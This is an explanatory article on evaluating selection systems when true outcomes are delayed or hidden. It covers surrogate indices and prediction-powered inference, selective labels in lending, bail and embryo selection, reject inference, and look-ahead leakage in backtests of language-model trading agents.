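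The correction widens the interval. In this example, a 95% interval would extend about 7 points either side of the corrected estimate, compared with 3.5 for the predictions alone and nearly 10 for the matured cases alone. The uncorrected predictions have the narrowest interval, from −0.3 to +6.7, but it is the only one of the three that excludes the true value.

A refined version called PPI++ sets how much weight the predictions get. If they are useless, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the cases whose true outcomes are known.

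Prediction-powered inference does not need Prentice's condition, but the matured cases must be a random sample of all cases. They would not be if a clinic counted every case with a known result as matured, because failures become known first. The clinic should count a case as matured only once enough time has passed for a birth, even if the transfer failed long before. Even then, the oldest cases can safely stand in for the newest only if the selector's effect has not changed in the meantime.

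### When the index fails without warning

Chen compared seven methods on eleven kinds of simulated data, with up to 2,000 simulated experiments per setting. The main setting had 10,000 people, and the outcomes of 20% had matured. When the whole effect passed through the proxy, the surrogate index cut the typical error by about two-thirds compared with using matured cases alone, while PPI++ cut it by less than a third.

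Chen also simulated a trial that enrols people over four weeks and waits two weeks for each outcome. After two and a half weeks, the index gave as narrow an interval as waiting the full six weeks for every outcome. PPI++ saved about half a week.

Chen then let part of the effect bypass the proxy. When 20% of the effect bypassed it, the index's 95% intervals contained the true effect in only 68% of experiments. This fell to 2% of experiments when 40% bypassed it, and to none when 60% did. The PPI++ intervals contained the true effect in 95% to 96% of experiments throughout.

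An obvious safeguard is to compare the two estimates and distrust the index when they differ by more than chance would explain. Chen tested this diagnostic and found a range of violations that make the index's intervals unreliable but usually go undetected. With 10,000 people, the intervals contained the truth less than 90% of the time once about 9% of the effect bypassed the proxy, but the diagnostic detected the problem in at least half of experiments only once that share reached 37%. At 20%, it detected the problem in only 14% of experiments.

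More data moves the band but doesn't close it. With 100,000 people, it runs from about 3% to 16%. A larger sample makes a given bias easier to detect, but it also narrows the index's interval, so a smaller bias can push the true value outside it. Chen located the band for only one kind of violation, and its width may differ for others. In the same simulations, with 20% or 40% of the effect bypassing the proxy, the index's interval contained the true value only about 70% of the time when the diagnostic detected no violation.

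Two public marketing experiments show the same problem in real data. In the Hillstrom experiment, a retailer sent advertising emails to a random two-thirds of 64,000 customers. The proxy is a visit to the website and the outcome is a purchase. The emails raised the share of customers who visited from 10.6% to 16.7%, and the share who bought something from 0.57% to 1.07%. Visitors also became more likely to buy, with the share who did rising from 5.4% to 6.4%. An index that uses one purchase rate for all visitors leaves out this increase, so it estimates the gain in purchases at about 0.37 percentage points instead of 0.50.

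In each of 500 runs, Chen hid a random 80% of the purchase records and checked how well each method recovered the full-data result. The index's intervals contained that result in 7% of runs, and the diagnostic flagged a problem in 11%. The PPI++ intervals contained it in 97% of runs, but PPI++ was only 3% more accurate than using the matured cases alone.

The pattern is similar in the Criteo experiment, a randomised test of online advertising with almost 14 million users. Chen drew samples of different sizes from it to see how large a sample the diagnostic needed to start working.

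| Users in sample | Index intervals containing the full-data result | PPI++ intervals containing it | Diagnostic raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 85% | 90% | 27% |
| 30,000 | 66% | 85% | 20% |
| 100,000 | 18% | 94% | 20% |
| 300,000 | 0% | 95% | 22% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 92% | 56% |
| 3,000,000 | 0% | 97% | 100% |

At 300,000 users, the index's intervals never contained the right answer, yet the diagnostic gave no warning nearly four times in five. It took a million cases for a warning to become more likely than not, and few clinics or lenders will ever have that many.

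The table also shows that PPI++ is unreliable for purchases. They are so rare that, in a sample of 30,000, the matured part of the control group contains about two on average, too few for any reliable correction. The same limit would apply to a coding agent's rare but serious security holes, even if the agent has made many changes.

Adding proxies to an index helps only if they capture some of the treatment's effect that the existing proxies miss. Chen built a simulation from the Criteo data and added a measure of engagement that captured half of the effect that visits had missed. The index still understated the gain by 31.5%, and the diagnostic flagged fewer than 6% of runs. Chen recommends PPI++ as the main analysis when outcomes mature at random and are not too rare, and the index as a sensitivity check. A team that wants to rely on the index should justify that choice before seeing the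 results, using earlier studies or knowledge of how the treatment works.

A biased estimate may still be good enough for choosing among options. Chen simulated a company that runs 200 small experiments and launches every change with a statistically significant gain. The company missed 84% of the possible benefit when it relied only on matured outcomes, because most real gains were too small to detect. It missed 74% with PPI++ and 40% with the index. The crudest method, which multiplies the effect on the proxy by a single slope, slightly overstated effects but missed only 36%.

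These results assume that launching a useless change does no harm and that the proxy nearly always moves in the same direction as the true outcome. When Chen made the proxy move in the opposite direction in 10% of the experiments, the index led to about three harmful launches per 200 experiments, up from 0.2. It still missed less of the benefit than PPI++ did. A company might accept the extra harmful launches if it can undo them, but a clinic can't undo a transfer.

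### A four-level check

Meta's open-source package proxymate arranges many of these tests so that each result determines the next step. A team evaluating a selection system can follow the same order.

1. Gather past cases that have both the proxy and the true outcome, and check that they resemble the cases the team wants to judge. If they don't, give more weight to the kinds of case that are too rare in the records. If a few cases then carry most of the weight, stop and collect more outcomes.
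2. Compare proxy and outcome case by case. Subtract a constant error, and recalibrate probabilities that are too high or too low. If the proxy ranks cases badly, replace it, because no later adjustment can fix that.
3. Compare the overall answers. Calculate the effect once from the proxy and once from the outcome, and check whether they agree in sign and size and whether the proxy's interval contains the outcome's estimate. If the proxy is biased, apply prediction-powered inference. If it already agrees, leave it alone: Darmon and colleagues prove that correcting an adequate proxy only adds error.
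4. Repeat the comparison across past experiments, sites or periods. Fit a line that predicts the true effect from the proxy effect, and test it on each experiment in turn after leaving that one out. Fewer than five experiments are too few for this, and the estimates usually become stable at about ten.

Meta's unpaid-revenue model shows why a failure at the second level need not end the matter. It was imprecise for individual cases, but across experiments the line had a slope of 0.98, and proxy and outcome agreed on direction in 23 of 27 comparisons. It could not predict the size of an effect in an experiment left out of the fit. Meta therefore uses it to decide whether to go ahead with a change, and waits for the mature figure when the exact size matters. (Meta altered the published numbers somewhat for confidentiality.)

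Darmon and colleagues describe six uses of the package. Four ended with an accepted proxy, one of them after adjustment. In the other two, every candidate proxy failed.

One of the failures concerned scams on a messaging platform. Expert reviewers had labelled about 42,000 of more than a million accounts, and the team wanted a cheaper substitute for their judgment. The candidates were a larger human review and two classifiers built on language models. But the labelled accounts came from a review queue full of accounts that someone had already flagged, and 31.9% of them were scams. Weighting them to match the whole platform lowered the estimated scam rate to 3.0%, but this estimate was uncertain because a small group of accounts received much of the weight.

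The larger human review had agreed well with the experts on the labelled accounts, but on the weighted data it caught only 17% of scams, while the two classifiers caught 30% and 32%. Prediction-powered inference using the larger human review estimated the scam rate at 10.7%, more than three times the weighted estimate, because it corrected the proxy against an unrepresentative sample. Meta rejected all three proxies and began work on a combination of several proxies.

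The other failure was a measure of advertisement quality, which Meta had planned to use to train a personalisation model. The check showed that the candidate proxies were biased, and Meta did not deploy a model trained on them.

An embryo clinic would also have difficulty at the first level because it has outcomes only for transferred embryos. Weighting can correct for differences the clinic recorded, such as age or embryo grade, but not for anything the embryologist saw and didn't record.

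## Estimating performance when only chosen options have outcomes

A judge can learn whether a defendant would come back to court only by releasing him before trial. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, used bail to illustrate this gap, called selective labels, which also occurs in the records of lenders and clinics. Testing a new selector on such records means relying on data from the system it should improve, as D’Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*.

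The usual correction is *reweighting*. If a lender accepted one in four self-employed applicants, each accepted applicant counts four times, to represent three refused applicants as well. As in the embryo clinic, the weights can't correct for anything the decision-maker saw but didn't record.

Suppose 100 applicants have identical records. A loan officer talks to each of them and learns that half have a steady job. Of those 50, 2 would default, compared with 10 of the other 50. The officer accepts everyone with a steady job and doesn't write down why. Reweighting counts each accepted applicant twice and estimates 4 defaults among the 100, when the true number is 12. A new model that uses only the records has no information to distinguish the two groups. If it accepts 50 of the 100, the lender will expect 2 defaults and get about 6. Collecting more data of the same kind would make the estimate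 more precise without correcting this error.

### A new model with 150 unknown loans

A lender has 1,000 applicants. Its old rule accepted 600 of them, of whom 30 (5%) defaulted. A new model would accept a different set of 600. Assume every loan has run long enough for its result to be known.

| Who accepts | Applicants | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 450 | 18 (4%) |
| Old rule only | 150 | 12 (8%) |
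| New model only | 150 | Unknown |
| Neither | 250 | Unknown |

The new model's 4% is based only on loans with known results, which leaves out a quarter of the loans it would make. Comparing that figure with the old rule's 5% is therefore not enough to justify recommending the new model.

Both selectors choose the same 450 borrowers, so their results can differ only because of the *discordant picks*, the borrowers chosen by just one of them. The new model replaces 150 borrowers, 12 of whom (8%) defaulted, with 150 newcomers. It is better only if fewer than 8% of the newcomers default. The methods below estimate this unknown default rate, and each assumes more than the one before it.

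### Worst-case bounds

The lender can start by assuming nothing about how many of the 150 newcomers would default. The new model's default rate is then between 3% (18 of 600 loans, if none of them default) and 28% (168 of 600, if all of them do). The new model could therefore be anywhere from two percentage points better than the old rule to 23 points worse.

This range is 25 points wide because 25% of the new model's loans have no outcome. A million applicants in the same proportions would give the same range. It narrows only if the two selectors agree more often. If they differed on 12 of the 600 loans, the range would be two points wide. Worst-case bounds are therefore most useful for judging small revisions of an existing selector. If a clinic's new model picks a different embryo for 40% of patients, the bounds leave a 40-point range for its birth rate, which is of little use to the clinic.

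Hidden outcomes can also make it impossible to tell which of two models has the worse large errors. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) gives an example in which only a quarter of cases have a known outcome, half of them good and half bad. One predictor always says "good" and the other always says "bad", so they look equally accurate on the records. Mansouri compares each predictor's average error over the half of all cases where it does worst. If every hidden outcome is good, the first predictor scores 0.25 and the second scores 1, the worst possible. If every hidden outcome is bad, the scores swap, but the records are the same either way.

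Even so, a team can sometimes prove, without assuming anything about the missing outcomes, that its current algorithm should be replaced. Suppose a lender accepted 90% of the applicants with a certain profile, and 80% of those accepted defaulted. Then at least 72% of all applicants with that profile would default if given loans, even if the rejected 10% would all have repaid. Predicting default for this group is therefore right more often than predicting repayment.

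In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) work out the general case for two groups of people, such as two races. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong classifications and unfairness by the gap between the groups' acceptance rates. A result is on the *frontier* if no algorithm can improve one of these measures without worsening another. They give a test of whether the current algorithm could be on the frontier under any possible values of the missing outcomes. If it could not, they construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. This could matter in court, because courts applying American employment law consider whether an employer could have used a less discriminatory procedure that served its purposes. The paper is a preliminary draft and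 does not yet apply the method to real data.

### Limits on how different the refused applicants can be

Nobody expects all 150 newcomers to default. A *sensitivity analysis* replaces the worst case with a stated limit on how far the hidden outcomes can differ from the known ones. Suppose the lender's staff agree that the newcomers would default at one to three times the 4% rate of the 450 shared borrowers. Then 6 to 18 newcomers would default, and the new model's default rate would be 4% to 6%. This range is much narrower than 3% to 28%, but the old rule's 5% is still in the middle of it.

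Calculating the point where the decision changes is often more useful. Here, the new model stops being better once newcomers default at twice the rate of the shared borrowers. The staff can then discuss whether that is plausible, which is easier than estimating the newcomers' default rate.

Mansouri sets the limit on odds instead of rates, which prevents a probability from rising above 100%. (The odds of default are the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment.) Let *p* be the default probability among accepted applicants with certain recorded characteristics. For refused applicants with the same characteristics, the odds may be up to Γ times higher or lower. Their default probability can then be at most:

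Γ*p* / (1 − *p* + Γ*p*)

With *p* at 4% and Γ at 2, the limit is 7.7%, and the new model's overall default rate is at most 4.9%. With Γ at 3, the limit is 11.1% and the overall rate can reach 5.8%. The new model is certain to beat the old rule only if Γ is below about 2.1. This calculation uses 4% for every newcomer, but in practice the lender should estimate *p* for each one from similar accepted applicants. These estimates will usually be higher than 4%, because the old rule refused these people as too risky.

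A sensitivity analysis is only as reliable as the limit it assumes, and that limit can't be determined from the records. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) tries to reduce the guesswork by using whichever factors behind the selection were recorded. In its experiments, the estimates of a model's error improved as more of those factors became available, and were still good with only one.

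The analysis can also show which missing outcomes are worth finding. Some are recorded in another organisation's files, as when a patient goes to a different hospital after treatment. Mansouri ranks the hidden cases by how much uncertainty each would remove per unit of cost. Finding an outcome has no value if the model's large errors would be the same either way. Mansouri tested the ranking on loans from LendingClub, an American lender, by hiding some of the known repayment results. Recovering about 16% of the hidden results in the recommended order removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about large errors, for a fixed definition of "large", while recovering the same number at random removed 16%.

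A refused loan has no outcome. The lender might look up how the applicant repaid a different lender, but that loan may have differed in size, interest rate or date.

### Comparing lenient with strict decision-makers

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called *contraction*, which relies on some decision-makers accepting more people than others. It requires cases to reach decision-makers at random, so that their caseloads differ only by chance.

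Suppose a lender randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to each of two loan officers. The lenient officer accepts 800, of whom 56 default. The strict officer accepts 600, of whom 30 default.

1. Take the lenient officer's 800 borrowers, whose results are all known.
2. Rank them by the new model's predicted risk.
3. Remove the 200 riskiest, which leaves 600, the same number that the strict officer accepted.
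4. Compare the defaults among these 600 with the strict officer's 30.

If 24 of the remaining 600 defaulted, their default rate is 4%, one point below the strict officer's. The lender did not have to guess any outcomes. It also doesn't matter what the strict officer noticed but didn't record, because the comparison uses that officer's actual results on an equivalent group of applicants. But the samples are small, so the 95% interval for the difference is wide, from 3.3 points in the model's favour to 1.3 points against it.

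Contraction tests a slightly different selector from the one the lender wants to use. The model removes people from the lenient officer's list but can't add any of the 200 whom that officer refused, so contraction can't estimate what would happen if the lender accepted more than 800 applicants. If the officer refused people for good reasons that are not in the records, some of the model's measured performance comes from the officer's judgment. This problem is smaller if the lenient officer accepts nearly everyone.

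Many organisations have no lenient decision-maker. An automated lender applies one cutoff to every applicant, though it may have temporarily lowered that cutoff in the past. Embryologists transfer one embryo at a time, so even the most lenient of them leaves most of a patient's embryos without an outcome.

Differences in leniency can also help estimate the outcomes of people whom nobody accepted. The lenient officer's records put the default rate among all applicants between 5.6% (if none of the 200 refused applicants would have defaulted) and 25.6% (if all would have). The strict officer's records give a range of 3% to 43%. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) shows that getting a single figure instead of a range requires all the decision-makers to rely on unrecorded information in the same way. A range doesn't require this condition, and it becomes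 narrower when decision-makers differ in how they use the recorded information.

The condition is hard to verify, but *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) describes two partial checks for recruiters who choose applicants to interview. The first tests whether lenient recruiters are more likely than strict ones to interview every kind of applicant. They were, by similar amounts across demographic and educational groups. The second tests whether lenient and strict recruiters differ in how well they use unrecorded information. Researchers train a model on the applicants whom lenient recruiters chose and use it to predict how many of the strict recruiters' choices the firm will hire. If lenient recruiters use this information better, the predictions will be too high.

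### Reweighting and its second condition

Reweighting produces a single estimate and doesn't require several decision-makers, but it relies on more assumptions. The first is that the records contain everything relevant to both the decision and the outcome, which was not true in the example of the loan officer who asked about jobs. The second is that every kind of applicant had some chance of being accepted.

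A lender with a fixed cutoff violates the second condition even if its records are complete. If the old rule refused everyone with a recent bankruptcy, reweighting the accepted applicants cannot make them represent that group. If it accepted one in 50 of them, each one accepted counts 50 times, so a single default can change the result. For this reason, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* warns that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything the experts knew.

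*Doubly robust* methods combine the weights with a second model that predicts the outcome directly. The estimate is right if either the weights or the predictions are right. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) extends this approach to selectors that will also be used on a different population from the one in the records, such as a lender's applicants in a new country. But the weights and the predictions use the same recorded characteristics, so neither can correct for what the loan officer learned in conversation.

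### Filling in the missing outcomes

Lenders have long tried to guess how refused applicants would have behaved, a practice they call *reject inference*. They use it mainly to train models, but it can also serve to evaluate them. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, propose an evaluation method that works as follows:

1. Assemble a test set of accepted applicants, with their results, and refused applicants, without. Both should come from the same period and appear in the lender's usual proportions.
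2. Give each refused applicant a default probability, taken from the score that the lender used at the time or from its current model.
3. Draw a default or a repayment for each refused applicant at random, with that probability.
4. Calculate the new model's AUC, default rate or any other measure on the whole set.
5. Repeat with fresh draws until the average settles.

They call this *Bayesian evaluation* because it starts from a prior belief about the refused applicants. Suppose the old score gave the 150 newcomers an average default probability of 9%, or 13.5 expected defaults. The new model's overall default rate would then be 31.5 out of 600, or 5.25%, slightly worse than the old rule. The default rate can be calculated directly from the average probability, without random draws, but measures such as the AUC need the draws because they depend on how pairs of applicants compare.

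The weakness is that the old score determines the outcomes assumed for refused applicants. If it was wrong about some group of them, the evaluation will repeat the error. The evaluation will also tend to favour models that resemble the old one, because they rank refused applicants as the old score does.

Kozodoi and colleagues could check how much this matters in practice because Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applicants at random, including people it would normally refuse. Few researchers have such data. Most earlier studies of reject inference tested their methods only on accepted applicants, which left no way to check whether the guesses about refused applicants were right.

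Of Monedo's 39,579 ordinary borrowers, 39% fell at least three months behind, compared with 66% of the applicants approved at random. Monedo usually accepted 20% to 40% of applicants, which implies that roughly 73% to 84% of those it refused would have fallen behind.

The researchers trained models on ordinary borrowers, estimated the models' performance with four methods, and compared the estimates with the actual results on the random sample. The bad rate in the table is the share who fell behind on payments among the 20% to 40% of applicants the model ranked safest.

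| Evaluation method | Typical error in AUC | Typical error in bad rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore refused applicants | 0.123 | 3.6 |
| Reweighting | 0.128 | 3.2 |
| Doubly robust | Not applicable | 11.7 |
| Bayesian evaluation | 0.011 | 1.3 |

For the bad rate, reweighting was barely better than ignoring the refused applicants, and for the AUC it was slightly worse. The doubly robust method, the most sophisticated of the standard corrections, did worst. Kozodoi and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of predicting a model's errors from 2,409 recorded characteristics and to the changes they had to make to apply the method to lending.

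Bayesian evaluation did well under favourable conditions. Monedo approved loans automatically, so few decisions depended on anything outside its data, and the old scores contained useful information about the people it refused. In simulations where staff overrode the score for unrecorded reasons, Bayesian evaluation was less accurate but still beat the alternatives. Even with heavily corrupted scores, it was more accurate than ignoring refused applicants. In the basic simulation, ignoring them gave a predicted bad rate of 1.4%, when the true rate was 21%. The evidence comes from one lender, and several of the researchers worked there at the time. Bayesian evaluation will probably be less accurate in a clinic or court where people make the decisions.

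To put a value on better evaluation, the researchers used each method to choose what share of applicants to accept, then calculated the resulting profit with simulated loan sizes and interest rates. When the average loan was $375 and the lender lost half of it in a default, Bayesian evaluation produced $29.27 more profit per loan than the other methods. That figure may be too high, because the same paper reports a maximum gain of 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 on a $375 loan. The gain disappears when the lender loses very little or nearly all of the loan in a default, because every method then leads to the same acceptance rate.

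### Why better training helped less

Using refused applicants to train a better model was worth only $2.97 per loan. The next table shows how models trained in different ways performed on the random sample.

| Training method | AUC | Bad rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count every refused applicant as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Ignore refused applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Two-step Heckman model | 0.803 | 23.8% |
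| Parceling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Counting every refused applicant as bad was the worst choice by far. It mislabels the 16% to 27% of them who would have paid, and it trains the model to reproduce the old rule's refusals.

*Parceling* sorts refused applicants into bands by score and labels some in each band as defaulters, usually at a higher rate than among accepted applicants with similar scores. It works if the lender guesses correctly how much higher the rate should be. The *Heckman model* (1979) models the lender's decision and the borrower's repayment together and allows unrecorded factors to affect both. It does poorly when the old score was accurate, because acceptance and repayment are then too closely related to separate. In the simulations, it outperformed the researchers' method only when staff overrode more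 than about a fifth of the score's decisions.

That method, *bias-aware self-learning*, fills in outcomes for only some of the refused applicants. It sets aside those who differ most from accepted applicants, because guesses about them are unreliable, and those who differ least, because they add little information. A simple model then labels only the cases it is most confident about, and a more powerful model learns from the enlarged data. In simulations, this recovered about a quarter of the accuracy lost to selective labels. Labeling all the refused applicants did worse, because labeling errors outweighed the benefit of a more complete sample.

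### Accepting some applicants at random

Monedo's random approvals did more to settle these questions than any of the corrections. Random acceptance makes reweighting valid by design. The lender knows each applicant's chance of acceptance because it set that chance, and nothing an officer noticed can have influenced it.

To compare two selectors, a lender only needs to sample from the refused applicants whom the new model would accept. In the loan example, the 250 applicants whom both selectors refuse can't affect the comparison. Suppose the lender approves 400 applicants at random, over several months, from those whom only the new model would accept, and 8% default. The 95% interval for this group's default rate is 8% plus or minus about 2.7 percentage points. Because the group makes up a quarter of the new model's loans, the uncertainty in the model's overall default rate is only about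 0.7 points.

These loans don't necessarily lose money. With the figures used earlier for a five-year loan (£1,500 profit if repaid, £7,000 loss on an early default), a group with an 8% default rate would earn an average of £820 per loan. Approving applicants far below the cutoff costs much more, and a default also harms the borrower. The nearest equivalent in medicine is a non-selection study, in which the people who choose don't see the score.

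### Asking experts what would have happened

Random acceptance can't reveal some outcomes, because nobody would allow the experiment. After a cardiac arrest, many patients remain in a coma, and doctors and families may decide to stop life support. If they do, the patient dies, and no one can know whether he would have woken up. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 such patients. For 1,429 of them (57%), a decision to limit treatment or a fatal complication hid the outcome.

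Earlier researchers often counted these deaths as failures to recover. A model trained that way largely learns to predict when doctors give up. If doctors then use its predictions, they will be more likely to give up on the same kinds of patient, and the resulting deaths will appear to confirm the predictions.

Shen and colleagues instead used judgments from an earlier clinical study. Three to five experts had reviewed each uncertain case and estimated the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. The researchers evaluated each model twice, against actual outcomes where these existed and against the experts' estimates for the uncertain cases. Models with similar AUCs on the known cases gave noticeably different probabilities for the uncertain ones. When the researchers trained their own model to agree more closely with the experts,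 its accuracy on the known cases generally fell.

Conventional testing on the known cases would have missed both findings, and the uncertain patients are the ones for whom doctors most need a prognosis. But agreement with experts doesn't establish accuracy, because experts trained in the same tradition as the treating doctors may share their pessimism, and no later outcome will reveal the error. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes filling in outcomes only where experts consistently make the same decision, but those experts may also share a mistake.

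### Discarded embryos counted as failures

Developers of embryo models have used the same shortcut, with a large effect on their published results. *Robust and generalizable embryo selection based on artificial intelligence* (Berntsen, Rimestad and colleagues, 2022) reports results for the first version of iDAScore with and without it. The test set contained 17,249 embryos. Clinics had transferred 2,212 of them with a known result, and embryologists had discarded the rest, mostly on appearance. The model predicted a heartbeat with an AUC of 0.67 among the transferred embryos, and 0.95 when the discarded embryos were included and counted as failures.

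The higher AUC averages two kinds of comparison, because it compares successes both with transferred embryos that failed and with embryos that embryologists had discarded. About 30% of the transferred embryos in the full data set succeeded. If the same was true in the test set, the failures included roughly 1,560 transferred embryos and 15,040 discarded ones, so about 91% of the comparisons were between a success and a discarded embryo. For the average to reach 0.95, the model must have ranked the success higher in about 98% of those. A model that did equally well on them but ranked transferred embryos at random would still have an AUC of 0.93.

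Adding discarded embryos to the training data had the same one-sided effect in a preliminary experiment. The AUC over all embryos rose from 0.91 to 0.95, but the AUC on transferred embryos stayed at 0.69.

*Embryo selection with artificial intelligence* (Kragh and Karstoft, 2021) argues that a model meant to sort all of a patient's embryos without human help should be tested on all of them, including the poor ones. The higher figure, an AUC of 0.95, is useful for that purpose because it shows that iDAScore can largely reproduce the embryologists' first sorting. The relevant figure for the harder choice between the embryos that remain is 0.67. A comparison of models should never mix the two kinds of figure. An earlier model, IVY, became known for an AUC of 0.93, which also covered all of the patients' embryos. Dirican lists AUCs of 0.62 to 0.71 for the second version of iDAScore, but *Development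 and validation of deep learning based embryo selection* (Lassen, Kragh and colleagues, 2023) reports that these cover only transferred embryos.

Leaving out the discarded embryos creates a different bias when developers compare a model with embryologists. Suppose a clinic transfers only embryos with the top grade. All the embryos with known results then have the same grade, so the grade has an AUC of 0.5 among them, however well it separates good embryos from bad ones overall. A new model's scores still vary among these embryos, so the model can look better than the embryologists merely because the clinic used their grades to choose which embryos to transfer. Kragh and Karstoft consider this kind of bias unavoidable whenever researchers use past records to compare a model with the practice that produced them.

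A newer design at least gives embryologists and a model the same task. In *Evaluating the concordance between AI-based and conventional embryo selection* (2026), both looked at pairs of embryos and tried to pick the one that had led to a pregnancy. The model did significantly better by McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs that one side got right and the other got wrong. But every embryo in such a test was one a clinic had already chosen to transfer, so the result can't show how the model would do with the embryos that the clinic didn't transfer, some of which the model might have ranked first.

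## Replaying past decisions without using later knowledge

In a *backtest*, evaluators replay past decisions to see what a new selector would have chosen and how those choices would have turned out. A lender can test a model on old five-year loans this week instead of waiting five years for the outcomes of new ones. But the replay is fair only if the selector makes each decision without information from after the original decision date.

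### The procedure

Suppose a lender wants to know in December 2026 how a new model would have chosen among the applicants of January 2021.

1. Fix the decision date, 1 January 2021.
2. Rebuild the applicants' records as they stood on that date, without later corrections.
3. Train the model only on outcomes that had matured by then. If the outcome is full repayment over five years, that means loans made before January 2016.
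4. Let the model choose as many applicants as the lender approved.
5. Score its choices on what happened afterwards. Applicants whom the lender refused still have no outcome, so the lender needs the corrections described earlier.
6. Move the date forward and repeat, because one date tests the model in only one economy.

Developers often skip the third step by splitting their cases at random into training and test sets, which lets the model learn from loans made after the ones it is tested on. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading systems built on language models, warns that a model that does well on random splits can do much worse when the data is split chronologically.

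It is hard to reconstruct what was known when a past decision was made, because the data may have been revised since. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of Enron, which drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many databases hold only the revised figures, so a replay of a decision made in 2000 would use numbers that no investor had at the time.

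Even a few hours of later knowledge can change the result of a replay. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a simple rule that buys a stock after good company news and bets against it after bad news. The rule gained 0.32% per trade when Wang matched each headline to that day's closing price. It lost 0.07% per trade when Wang used the time of publication and traded at the next opening price, because 178 of the headlines had come out after the market closed.

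Wang also describes a check for such leaks, which replaces all data after a chosen date with random values and runs the replay again. If any input the selector receives up to that date changes, later data is leaking in. With decision days as the chosen dates, the check caught all 48 leaks that Wang planted, but with dates at fixed points in the period, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data.

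### Loans too young to judge

Suppose every loan still being repaid has a 0.5% chance of defaulting each month. Statisticians call this chance the *hazard*. The share in default after *t* months is 1 − 0.995^*t*, or 5.8% after 12 months, 11.3% after 24 and 16.5% after 36.

A lender that doubles its lending every year has 1,000 loans aged 36 months, 2,000 aged 24 months and 4,000 aged 12 months. About 625 of these loans (8.9%) have defaulted. A lender with equal numbers at each age would have a default rate of 11.2%, so the growing lender looks safer even though every loan carries the same risk.

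Suppose the growing lender wants to estimate the share of its loans that default within 36 months. The true share is 16.5%, but the estimate depends on how the lender treats the 6,000 younger loans.

| Treatment of loans younger than 36 months | Estimated default rate |
|---|---|
| Count those not in default as good | 8.9% |
| Drop those not in default, keep the defaults | 42.8% |
| Drop all of them | 16.5% |

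The second treatment is wrong because it keeps defaults of every age but only the 835 good loans that have reached 36 months. The third is correct here, but it uses only the oldest seventh of the loans, so it can't detect a recent change in risk.

Immature outcomes can also make one selector look better than another when it isn't. If the old model's loans are three years old and the new model's are one year old, the old model will have a default rate of 16.5% and the new one 5.8%, even if the two models are equally good.

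### Comparing loans at the same age

A *vintage*, or cohort, is a group of loans made in the same period. A vintage curve shows the share of those loans in default at each age, so the lender can compare new loans with old ones at the same age. In the next table, the newest loans are riskier than earlier ones.

| Loans made | Number | Default by 12 months | By 24 months | By 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
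| Three years ago | 1,000 | 5.8% | 11.3% | 16.5% |
| Two years ago | 2,000 | 5.8% | 11.3% | Not yet known |
| One year ago | 4,000 | 8.0% | Not yet known | Not yet known |

The deterioration shows immediately in the first column of default rates but not in the overall default rate, which at 10.2% is still below the 11.2% of the lender that isn't growing.

A *survival estimate* uses each loan for as long as the lender has observed it. In the constant-risk case, all 7,000 loans have completed their first year, and 94.16% survived it without default. Among the 3,000 older loans, 94.16% of first-year survivors also survived the second year, and among the oldest 1,000, the same share of second-year survivors survived the third. Multiplying the three rates gives a survival rate of 83.5%, so the estimated three-year default rate is 16.5%.

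*Weighting for censoring* gives the same answer through a different calculation. (A case is censored if observation stops before its outcome appears.) The lender can observe first-year defaults among all 7,000 loans, so each of those 409 defaults counts once. It can observe second-year defaults among only 3,000 of the 7,000, so each of those 165 counts 7/3 times. Each of the 52 third-year defaults counts seven times. The total is 1,158, or 16.5% of 7,000. The lender can use the same weights to calculate an AUC.

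Both methods assume that young loans will default at the rates older loans did. They also fail if loans disappear from the records for reasons related to risk, such as when the lender sells its worst loans to a debt collector.

Hospitals face the same problem when they test a model that predicts death within a year, because some patients never return and their records don't show whether they died. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated a model that flagged 75% of positive cases. Among the positive cases with known results, it flagged 63% when hard cases were more likely to have a known result and 85% when easy ones were. Weighting the known cases recovered the 75% figure both times, but the simulation supplied the exact probability that each result would be known, which a hospital would have to estimate.

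### When the model has already read the outcome

A language model's training text may include the outcomes of the decisions used in a backtest, or accounts of what followed, as when a model trained on text up to 2025 is tested on decisions from 2022. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements. For periods after the end of its training data (the *training cut-off*), the correlation was 0.25, and the interval included zero.

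Several studies have measured how far results fall after the model's knowledge cut-off. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran five trading agents on GPT-4o in two periods when the market rose by about the same amount, one before the cut-off and one after. The agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period, and their Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk, were 51% to 62% lower.

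Some of that fall may have nothing to do with memory. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) compared three standard models with a strategy of buying and holding five technology stocks. The models' advantage fell by 15 to 22 percentage points after the cut-off, but the result of a control that traded at random also fell by 10 points. The results of commercial models built to have no knowledge after January 2020 hardly changed. This suggests leakage in the standard models, but two periods and five stocks are too few to show how much.

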